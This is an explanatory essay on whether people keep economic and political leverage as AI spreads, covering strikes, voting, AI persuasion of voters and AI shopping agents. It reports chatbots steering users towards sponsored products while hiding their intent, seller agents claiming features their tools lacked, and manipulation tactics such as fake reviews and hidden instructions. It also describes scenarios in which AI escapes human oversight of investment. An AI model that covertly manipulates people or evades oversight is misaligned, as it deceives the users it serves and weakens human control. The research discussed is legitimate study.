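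Unlike the surgeon's time, though, the supply of AI can grow. Restrepo argues that if some essential tasks were left to people, the fixed supply of human work would hold back the whole economy, so growing compute would be used for those tasks too. Comparative advantage means that people would still have useful work to do alongside AI, but it doesn't set a lower limit on their wages. Striking would also give them almost no bargaining power, because an employer could replace them with compute at about the same price.

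Demand for human service is a better reason to expect some jobs to last. People may want a human therapist, waiter or musician even when a machine performs as well. Restrepo doubts that this preference will hold where results matter most, and asks whether parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Restrepo accepts that people may keep their jobs in hospitality, live performance and similar work, but expects the cost of a machine substitute to limit their pay.

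That limit exists only if enough compute can replace a person. Someone who goes to a concert to see a human play will not accept a machine at any price, so musicians' pay could rise with their audiences' incomes. But a musicians' strike would not stop power stations or food deliveries. Restrepo calls such work supplementary, because the economy can keep growing without more of it, and writes that if people stopped working in such an economy, "we would not be missed." Supplementary work might give many people a decent living but much less leverage than miners or nurses have had.

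Legal requirements can preserve leverage as well as income. If only a human judge can pass sentence, a strike by judges stops the courts however capable the software is. Union contracts can do something similar on a smaller scale. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how American screenwriters and actors struck in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, while some journalists' agreements require human oversight of AI-assisted work. The screenwriters' agreement did not settle whether studios may train AI on their scripts, which could help studios replace the writers.

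Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people reserve for humans, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of this work could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. But if AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, it would become hard to defend keeping human judges. The economy would also lose more output over time. In a simulation where a government slows automation to maximise wages, the loss is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced. Employers would have more and more to gain from persuading lawmakers to drop the rules protecting human work, and workers would need political influence to keep them.

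## Would voting still work if voters' labour were not needed?

Laws that reserve work for people last only as long as voters can defend them, but people don't need a job to vote. Pensioners' votes have helped protect their benefits, even though few of them did paid work. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for Americans who retired early, and eight days later the Senate passed a resolution against the proposal by 96 votes to 0. Between 2016 and 2020 the British government froze most benefits for people of working age but still raised the state pension by at least 2.5% every year.

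Pensioners, however, vote in countries that run on other people's work. Workers pay for pensions through their taxes, and they accept the cost partly because they have parents and expect to retire themselves. When a government runs out of money, pensioners' votes protect them much less. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 under pressure from its creditors, even though pensioners were a large part of the electorate.

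This reply is only partly right. Pensioners are a poor test, because no democracy has ever had an electorate that mostly did not work. But such an electorate would not necessarily be powerless. An automated economy might have far more money than Greece did, and people without jobs would be a majority, so they would not have to win over other voters. The British freeze suggests why numbers matter. People who claimed working-age benefits also had votes, but there were fewer of them, they were less likely to turn out, and other voters had less sympathy for them.

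A jobless majority could win any election if its members agreed on what they wanted. Its influence would also depend on whether it kept the right to vote, whether its members could tell which policies served them, and whether officials and soldiers obeyed the result.

### Keeping the right to vote

Elites have sometimes taken the vote back from people whose work they needed. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, and the region's farms depended on their labour. From 1890, Southern states removed most of them from the rolls with poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices, backed by violence. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The farms needed these men's work as much as before, but the federal government had stopped enforcing their rights.

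If economic need did so little to protect the vote there, people elsewhere would not automatically lose the vote when that need ended. Research on oil states also suggests this. Wiens and colleagues found that resource income made no appreciable difference to whether democracies survived, though they had almost no data on democracies that lived mainly on such income.

Elected leaders who weaken democracy today tend to take over courts, broadcasters and election commissions, and then hold elections they expect to win. They rarely abolish voting, so automation probably threatens the right to vote itself less than any other part of democracy.

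### Getting the result obeyed

In January 2021 Donald Trump called Brad Raffensperger, the official in charge of Georgia's elections, and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Trump had lost the state by. Raffensperger refused. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down by 190 to 0. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

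A ruler who needs fewer people has less to fear from such refusals. A forum post, *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, argues that this loss of leverage is a more basic danger to democracy than deepfakes or automated social media accounts, which manipulate information but leave the balance of power roughly as it was. Scholars often credit the survival of democracies to strong civic groups, the rule of law and established political parties, but the post argues that these institutions grew up in industrial societies, where citizens could cause trouble for rulers who ignored them, and may not work the same way in other kinds of society.

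Surveillance is the most developed part of this danger. Secret police forces used to need many informants and analysts, and the size of their staff limited how many people they could follow. AI can search camera footage, financial records and online posts without these workers. By 2019, at least 75 of 176 countries were using some form of AI surveillance, and 64 of them used facial recognition, according to an index the post cites from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. Many of these systems have ordinary policing uses, so the count doesn't measure how often governments use them against opponents.

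The post calls military automation its most speculative concern. Its main example is Replicator, an American programme that aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems. Even a force like that would need people to supply and repair it, but the fewer people it needs, the easier it is to find enough who will obey. Suppose a plan to overturn an election needs the cooperation of 200 officers, any of whom could stop it, and each has a 2% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 go along is about 2%. If the plan needs only ten people, the chance is about 82%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, and plotters choose people they trust, so the true figures would differ, but needing fewer people would still make the plan much easier to carry out.

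Refusal does not always help voters, though. In 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew an elected government, and civil servants in many countries have quietly obstructed policies that people voted for. An automated system that followed the law could carry out an election result more faithfully than some human officials have. Engineers could also build such systems to reject unlawful orders. Power would then lie with the people who write the instructions or can change them, a much smaller group than the thousands who staff an army or a tax office.

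### What work teaches voters

Jobs draw people into politics. The political scientists Henry Brady, Sidney Verba and Kay Schlozman argued in 1995 that people who run meetings, write letters and speak in front of colleagues can use the same skills in public life. They argued that these skills matter more for demanding activities, such as working on a campaign, than for voting, which takes little skill.

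Unions also help get people to the polls. James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighbouring American counties in different states, only one of which had passed a "right-to-work" law that weakens unions' finances. Turnout was 2 to 3 percentage points lower after such laws passed. That is enough to change a close election, but the great majority of voters kept voting.

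The effect of losing a job is less clear. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as two years earlier, and political organisations lost members. But Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found in 2014 that higher unemployment in the United States went with higher turnout, perhaps because a bad economy gives people with jobs a reason to vote too. Unemployed people may withdraw while worried people who still have jobs turn out. Nobody knows which response would dominate if most people did not have jobs.

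Work also teaches people things that help them judge policies. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models this using the example of a port. A customs specialist knows about inspections, a terminal operator knows how to load ships, and a smaller group of coordinators knows how inspections, berths and inland transport fit together. The specialists can judge a new inspection rule or a new crane, but the coordinators can more easily judge a plan to expand the whole port.

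In the model, each worker has one unit of knowledge to divide among fields. A worker's understanding of a policy is

β/ℓ, where β is the smallest value of *s*/*u* across the fields the policy involves.

Here *s* is the share of her knowledge in a field, *u* is the share the policy requires, and ℓ is a penalty for having to combine several fields. If a policy requires equal knowledge of customs and terminal operations, a coordinator who knows half of each has a β of 1. A penalty of 1.5 reduces her understanding to 0.67. A customs specialist who knows nothing about terminals scores zero. The penalty does not apply to a rule about customs alone, for which the specialist scores 1 and the coordinator 0.5.

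Two candidates then compete by putting effort into designing good policies. Voters who understand a policy better judge the candidates' versions more accurately, so candidates gain more from their effort. If *B* is the electorate's average understanding and effort *e* lowers a candidate's payoff by *e*²/2, each candidate's effort is half the square root of *B*. A fall in average understanding from 0.64 to 0.36 would cut effort from 0.4 to 0.3.

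AI could increase or reduce understanding of the whole system, depending on whose work it replaces. In one of Bonomi's examples, production draws on three fields, and 48% of workers know one field, 36% know two and 16% know all three. To extend the example, if AI took over all the work of the 16%, nobody's job would require knowledge of the whole system. If it saved the same amount of labour by doing a third of the work of those who know one field, the share who know all three would rise to 19%. Output would be the same in both cases. Firms have no reason to consider the effect on understanding, so even a small saving could lead them to automate coordination when automating narrow tasks would be better for society.

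The workers who keep broad jobs might also gain at other people's expense. When candidates in the model can direct spending to particular groups, they favour those who understand policy best, because those groups' votes respond most to what candidates offer. If candidates can direct enough of the budget this way, well-informed groups prefer to keep what they know to themselves, even if sharing it would take no effort.

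The survey evidence fits the model, but the differences are small. In a Dutch survey, people answered questions about parental leave and other family policies more accurately when the questions were closer to their occupation. An increase in closeness of one standard deviation was associated with a score 1.6 percentage points higher, compared with an average score of 49%. In a European Central Bank survey, people who supervised a team or helped to make strategic decisions scored about 2.6 points higher for each of those duties on questions about inflation and the bank's role. People who took on one of these duties between surveys gained 1.3 points. Neither survey shows that people's jobs caused them to know more.

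The model also assumes that everyone AI displaces finds another job. If most people did no paid work, they would have to learn about policy from school, the news, voluntary work or AI itself. Pensioners are again a misleading guide, because they can draw on decades of work experience when they vote. People who had never worked would lack that experience, though they would have more time to study what they were voting on.

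### Persuasion by AI

Political campaigns have always needed people to knock on doors and make phone calls. A party that loses its volunteers loses votes, so volunteers have some say in what it stands for. AI could do much of this work, and recent experiments suggest it would do it well.

Two large studies appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in late 2025. In the first, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote.

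The chatbots were most persuasive with people who had opposed the candidate they argued for. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot. Voters in Canada and Poland also moved towards candidates they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where many people presumably had weaker opinions.

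The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults who talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, shifted their ratings by almost 12 points compared with a control group. When the researchers combined every technique that helped, they estimated an average shift of 16 points, and 26 among people who initially disagreed.

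Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Telling the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. With extra training, a small, freely available model was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a campaign would not need the most expensive AI.

Newer models have since beaten expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI was also better at raising money when people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.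 Compared with a conversation about something else, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while one with professional canvassers, whose firm had worked for the charity for seven years, increased it by about 7 pence.

Speed seems to explain most of AI's advantage. AI replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion depended more on the number of factual claims than on their accuracy, and listeners mostly could not tell when claims were false.

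Outside the laboratory the effects would probably be much smaller. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 on an opinion scale still disagrees, so a shift on the scale does not necessarily change a vote. The participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and most people do not volunteer to argue with a campaign's chatbot for ten minutes. The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, AI's effect in the debating study had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

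Reach therefore matters more than persuasive skill. If a campaign persuaded one voter in twenty to hold such a conversation, and one in twenty-five of those changed sides, it would win over 0.2% of the electorate, which would decide only a very close race. The companies that run general-purpose assistants have much greater reach, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to their products every week, sometimes about politics. An assistant that leaned slightly to one side could influence the same users again before the earlier effect had faded. But assistants could also help voters check a politician's claims, and cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich lobby. The effect on ordinary people's influence therefore depends heavily on how honest the assistants are and who controls them.

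AI may be better at getting supporters to act than at changing opponents' minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and the participants were in a paid study, so turnout might rise by much less. Even so, a party that could use AI to get its supporters to vote would depend less on local branches and unions to do so.

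### Are politicians responding?

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined how politicians are responding to AI's effects on work, using about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find and classify speeches about AI and work, and checked its decisions against those of human coders. They found 5,317 such speeches, or about one in 285. But the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2026.

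Of the responses politicians proposed, 55% involved investing in AI or helping firms to adopt it, 22% regulating or restricting it, and 21% training. Only 2.3% involved compensating people through benefits, shorter working hours or a basic income. Among the calls for regulation, the largest group concerned copyright and the creative industries. The smallest group was speeches about how employers use software to manage and monitor staff, which bears more directly on workers' bargaining power.

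Parties differed more in whether they saw AI as a threat to workers than in how much they discussed it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view called it a threat. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly called it an opportunity. So did radical-right parties, even though earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for them. Social democrats, who have the closest historical ties to organised labour, were evenly split on whether AI was a threat but leaned towards supporting its adoption.

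The low figure for compensation may simply mean that few people have lost their jobs to AI so far. And parliamentary speeches show only what politicians talk about, not which laws they pass. But if a parliament waits until job losses are obvious, the people who lost their jobs might already have less power to demand a response.

Compensation might not satisfy those voters anyway. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. A fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income worth 120% of their salary. Of the workers Jacobs could classify, only about a quarter valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. The rest cared most about its purpose, the company of other people or the status it gave them. The offer was hypothetical,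 but the answers suggest that voters would have reasons to defend human work even if the government replaced their wages.

Fear of AI was not yet clearly linked to how people voted. People who thought AI would probably replace their own job were no more likely than others to support right-wing or populist parties. In Britain, those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to believe that the political and economic system was "rigged". The survey cannot show which belief came first, since people who already distrust the system may also expect AI to harm jobs.

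AI became a prominent issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*), but the news site Transformer judged that it had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Both could be right, because politicians often act on an issue before it loses them an election. Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well, so the industry's money did not simply override voters' choices. It thought strong AI laws had become much more likely, though they would still need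 President Trump's signature.

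## Would consumers still steer the economy?

Firms make what they can sell, so spending works like a vote on what to produce, except that people who spend more get more votes.

Suppose a town has 900 households that spend $1,000 a month each and 100 that spend $20,000 each. The first group is 90% of the households but accounts for only 31% of the spending, or $900,000 out of $2.9 million. If AI takes over much of their work and their spending halves, their share falls to 18%, or $450,000 out of $2.45 million. A builder with one plot of land then has more reason to build a few large houses than a block of small flats.

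Fixed costs can make the change abrupt. If a discount supermarket needs $500,000 a month in sales to stay open, it would have to close once the 900 households lost half their budget, even if they spent all the rest there.

Firms seem to introduce more new products where spending is growing. The economist Xavier Jaravel found that between 2004 and 2015, American shops added new products faster in the categories that richer households bought, where demand was growing faster. The extra competition held down prices in those categories, so prices rose more slowly for richer households than for poorer ones.

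AI could reduce ordinary people's influence as consumers by taking away the wages they spend. They could also lose influence if other buyers outspend them, or if they keep their money but let AI choose what to buy. A guaranteed income would help with lost wages but much less with the other two problems.

### Lost wages

Kulveit and colleagues point out that if AI replaced human labour, households would have much less to spend unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. National statistics on total consumer spending might not show the change, because people who owned shares in AI companies could spend more while others spent less.

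American consumer spending may already be very concentrated among high-income households. The research firm Moody's Analytics estimated that the top 10% of households by income accounted for about 49% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 36% three decades earlier. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which asks households what they buy, puts their share at only about a quarter.

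Both methods have weaknesses. Rich households are less likely to answer the survey, and the spending that people report adds up to much less than the national accounts show. Moody's estimates how much each income group saves, using Federal Reserve data on wealth, and treats the rest of the group's income as spending, so an error in the saving estimate becomes an error in spending. If a household earns $400,000 and saves $150,000, it spends $250,000. If Moody's put the household's saving at $100,000, it would estimate spending of $300,000, which is 20% too high.

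The trend is also disputed, because the survey shows a much smaller rise in the top group's share. The economists Mark Aguiar and Mark Bils tried to correct the survey by looking at what people bought. Between 1980 and 2010, richer households' purchases shifted towards luxuries by more than their reported total spending could explain, which suggested that these households were leaving out a growing part of what they spent. Aguiar and Bils concluded that inequality in spending had risen about as much as inequality in income. The top 10%'s true share is therefore probably above a quarter, though it could be well below half.

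### Buyers other than households

Most trade between firms ultimately serves consumers. A café buys beans because its customers want coffee. Consumers lose influence when the final buyer is someone else, such as a government or a company that keeps reinvesting its profits, not merely when firms buy more from one another. People can still influence what an elected government buys by voting. They would have no such influence over the "production web" that Critch and Russell imagined, in which automated companies need no human customers.

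A shrinking share of total spending doesn't necessarily make households worse off, because a baker won't turn away customers just because other people are spending more on computers. Households start to lose out when they and the other buyers want the same scarce things.

This has already happened with computer memory. In December 2025 the chipmaker Micron announced that it would stop selling its Crucial brand to consumers, because AI data centres were buying large amounts of memory and it wanted to supply its larger customers. That left people who wanted to upgrade a home computer with one fewer supplier. Some of the data centres run chatbots that consumers use, so part of the new demand still came indirectly from consumers.

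Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly all economic activity serves AI operations, such as building ever more computing capacity. Owners would seem to have little reason to want this, since most people want profits so that they can eventually spend them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may make investment decisions too quickly, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. There is little evidence on how far economies have moved in this direction. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that comparable worldwide data on the tasks firms delegate to AI do not yet exist.

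### Letting AI choose

People can also lose influence without losing any money if they let an AI agent choose for them. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with several steps, such as finding and buying a pair of shoes. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes assistance, where AI suggests products and the customer picks one, from delegation, where AI picks and the customer at most approves the purchase. Amazon already offers both. Its Buy for Me service can complete purchases from other companies' websites, and tens of millions of products are eligible.

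If people delegated their shopping to AI agents, the agents' habits would replace many of the small, unplanned choices behind most consumer influence. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI models in a mock online shop, where they chose products for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. If 1,000 people switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude, Fitbit would sell about 200 more of those watches, though nobody's taste had changed. In the experiment, some brands of stapler never sold.

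The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, and Allouah and colleagues randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three models favoured the top row. The estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, Claude would make about 77% of its purchases from that row, GPT-4.1 74% and Gemini 59%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

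Labels also affected the agents' choices. If a product had a 10% chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised it to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The researchers also asked an AI system to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share of sales by almost 24 percentage points.

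*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft experiment, gave sellers agents as well. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Depending on the model, the customers' agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. Taking the first suitable offer can be sensible when searching takes a lot of time or effort. But if most agents do it, a restaurant can gain more by replying quickly than by cooking better food or charging less.

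In the Microsoft experiment, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when Bansal and colleagues gave the shopping agents 100 search results instead of three. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, even though one of the main hopes for shopping agents is that they will compare far more products than a person has time for.

### Do newer models still have these biases?

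Newer models still show some of these biases, mostly when they have little information or stop checking too early.

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose among ten real data tools that were all advertised as providing information from Amazon. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer each question. Given the vendors' own descriptions, the agents picked a tool that worked in 87% to 89% of cases.

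AI sellers then rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds, instructed only to get their tool chosen more often. With four of the five seller models, the buyers kept choosing well. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers claimed features their tools lacked and copied one another until the descriptions looked alike. The buyers then took the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time, and their success rate fell to about 30%, close to the rate for random choice. A person reading the same descriptions might have done no better, so the failure came mainly from the sellers' claims.

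*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) also tested how agents search for facts. Ten models were given made-up questions and could take only three steps, each either running a search or opening a document. The researchers swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. Putting the misleading result first increased wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and about 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect almost disappeared for most models when they received all the evidence in full at the start.

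When the misleading result came first, Opus 5 often didn't open the correct document, but it never gave the wrong answer when it did. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the correct document and still gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. More checking would therefore help Opus 5 much more than GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent shopping for shoes could also take more than three steps, so the effect in ordinary shopping may be smaller.

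Sellers' wording affects AI shopping agents' choices at least as much as a listing's position does. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that adding a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" to a listing cut the accuracy of every model's shopping choices by 18.5% to 24.5%, while the order of the options barely affected Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning longer may not solve this problem. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that more reasoning changed which website designs swayed six leading models but did not make the models immune.

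In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such influence in money. They added a claim to one of two otherwise identical products and raised that product's price until an AI shopping agent chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, a claim that a product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a price increase of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. With Claude Sonnet, it offset only 1.8%. Some extra weight for best-sellers may be reasonable, since popular products are sometimes better. But the difference between the models means a shopper's choice of assistant could affect how much she pays.

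### Who the agent works for

These biases are mistakes, and AI companies have some reason to fix them. But a company that earns money from sellers might steer its customers on purpose. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) warns that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well such steering works. They asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that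 was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than one in six noticed any bias.

Persuasion changed which books the readers chose, and a publisher could pay for that. The experiment does not show that the readers ended up with worse books. The sponsored titles were picked at random, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar.

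Users can sometimes defeat this kind of steering by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI travel assistants that had been told certain airlines were sponsors. The assistants advised a user choosing between a sponsored flight and another at roughly half the price. Ten freely available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1% of the time when the user asked for the table first. This approach depends on the user suspecting a problem and on the assistant knowing about the cheaper flight.

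### What a loyal agent could do

An agent that served only its user could shop better than the user would. In Microsoft's market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all attempts at manipulation, including fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions. These tactics often worked on older and smaller models.

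People also make mistakes that an agent could avoid. Guo and colleagues base their economic model on one of them, giving too much weight to whatever stands out in a comparison. In an invented example, one coffee machine is worth $100 to a customer and costs $60, while another is worth $75 and costs $40. The first would leave her $40 better off and the second $35. But if the price difference stands out and she counts each dollar of cost as $1.50, the first seems to leave her only $10 better off and the second $15, so she buys the second. An agent that knew what she wanted would choose the first.

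Sellers would respond to delegation, though. In the model, customers who choose for themselves sometimes undervalue quality, which stops the makers of better products from charging more. An agent gives quality its full weight, so those makers can sometimes raise their prices. Delegation can leave customers as a group better or worse off, depending on which products the shopping site sells. The model also assumes the agent already knows exactly how much each customer will pay for quality, which no current agent does.

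Even an agent this loyal would change how people influence production. It could act on wishes they had told it about or ones it inferred from their past purchases. But people often discover what they like by browsing, and an agent that always bought what suited them last year would give firms less reason to try something new.

### Boycotts and ethical buying

Consumers never had very much power to steer the economy deliberately, so they have less of it to lose to AI. Kulveit and colleagues mention people who buy in line with their values, citing *The Myth of the Ethical Consumer*, a 2010 book by Timothy Devinney, Pat Auger and Giana Eckhardt.

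People say they care about ethics much more often than they pay for it. In a survey that Katherine White and her colleagues described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2019, 65% of people said they wanted to buy from brands that promote sustainability, but only about 26% did. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira put Fair Trade labels on coffee in 26 American supermarkets, and sales rose by almost 10%. When they also raised the price of the labelled coffee by 8% or 9%, sales of the more expensive variety held steady, but sales of the cheaper one fell by about 30%. Some shoppers will pay more for ethical products, but those on tight budgets often can't, and falling wages would put more people in that position.

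Boycotts have a mixed record. In 2020, after the head of the food company Goya praised Donald Trump, Trump's opponents called for a boycott and his supporters urged people to buy more. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, then returned to normal within three weeks. But the same researchers found that Bud Light's sales fell by about 28% over three months when conservatives boycotted it in 2023 over a promotion with a transgender influencer. Drinkers could easily switch to a nearly identical beer, and other people could see which one they had chosen.

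Companies sometimes give in to boycotts even when their sales hold up. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of large American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that concessions depended heavily on press coverage and the threat to a company's reputation. This kind of influence takes little money, so people might keep some of it after losing their wages, as long as companies still cared what the public thought of them.

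The boycotts that achieved the most were well organised. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, made up about three-quarters of the city's bus passengers when they began refusing to ride in December 1955. They ran car pools and held regular meetings for more than a year. The bus company lost much of its income, but the city ended segregation on its buses only after the Supreme Court ruled against the practice. Like a strike, the boycott worked partly because the company could not replace the people who took part.

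AI agents could make ethical buying easier. Many people who care how a company treats its workers don't have time to check every label, but they could tell an agent once to avoid certain companies and let it apply the rule to every purchase. A boycott wouldn't fade just because people forgot about it. The agent would still have to put its user's instructions ahead of any sponsor's and have reliable information about how companies behave. If sellers' agents exaggerated the sellers' ethics as freely as some agents exaggerated their tools in Tang and colleagues' experiment, even an agent that followed its user's instructions could buy from companies the user wanted to avoid.

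## Is human influence already falling?

Influence is harder to observe than income. A hospital's accounts show what it pays its nurses, but not what it would pay them if they had no way to strike.

The best evidence that AI was weakening people's influence would be that they won less through strikes, votes and complaints after institutions adopted AI, especially where it had replaced the most people. Researchers could, for example, compare nurses' contracts at hospitals that can use AI to keep wards open during a strike with those at hospitals that can't. Most available statistics instead cover wages, jobs and spending, which rise and fall for many other reasons.

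Good economic news would not refute the argument for gradual disempowerment, because people could get richer while losing relative influence. Low unemployment in 2026, for example, fits the argument as well as the view that nothing is wrong. Few early results could count against the argument, which is a weakness in the argument itself as well as in the data.

### What the argument's authors want to measure

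Kulveit and colleagues proposed a set of indicators for tracking human influence. Official statisticians regularly publish only one of the main ones.

| Proposed measure | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | Yes, as official statistics every quarter |
| AI's share of output, separate from labour and capital | No regular official series appears to exist |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Apparently not |
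| Spending by AI without human supervision | Apparently not |
| Complexity of legislation | Researchers do, at intervals |
| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | Only in part, such as counts of countries with AI surveillance |
| AI's share of widely read or watched content | Only as private estimates |

AI's share of output would be hard to define even with good data. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract that AI drafted using $5 of computing. National accounts count the $5 as a purchase and most of the rest as the firm's wages and profits. If AI did most of the work, its share should arguably be much larger than $5, but economists have no agreed way to calculate it.

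Counting decisions raises a similar problem. If a manager approves all 500 of an AI system's recommendations, the company can report that a person made every decision. It would be more useful to know how often people overrule AI, but according to Gondauri and Batiashvili, no worldwide dataset covers this yet.

The law was becoming more complex long before generative AI. QuantGov, a project at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, counts words such as "shall" and "must" in US federal regulations. The total rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to more than a million in the 2010s, so further growth would not show that AI was responsible. AI can also explain a complicated rule to someone who could not follow it alone, so complexity is a worse guide to how well people understand the law.

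### Workers' share of income

American workers received 52.7% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947, and about one percentage point below the 53.8% that the bureau had reported for the end of 2025. Early estimates can change, though. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, reported 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but a chart published in August showed 53.7% for the same quarter.

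A broader measure gives an even lower share. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which they made up less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The pay figure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, and gross domestic income includes items such as the rental value of owner-occupied homes.

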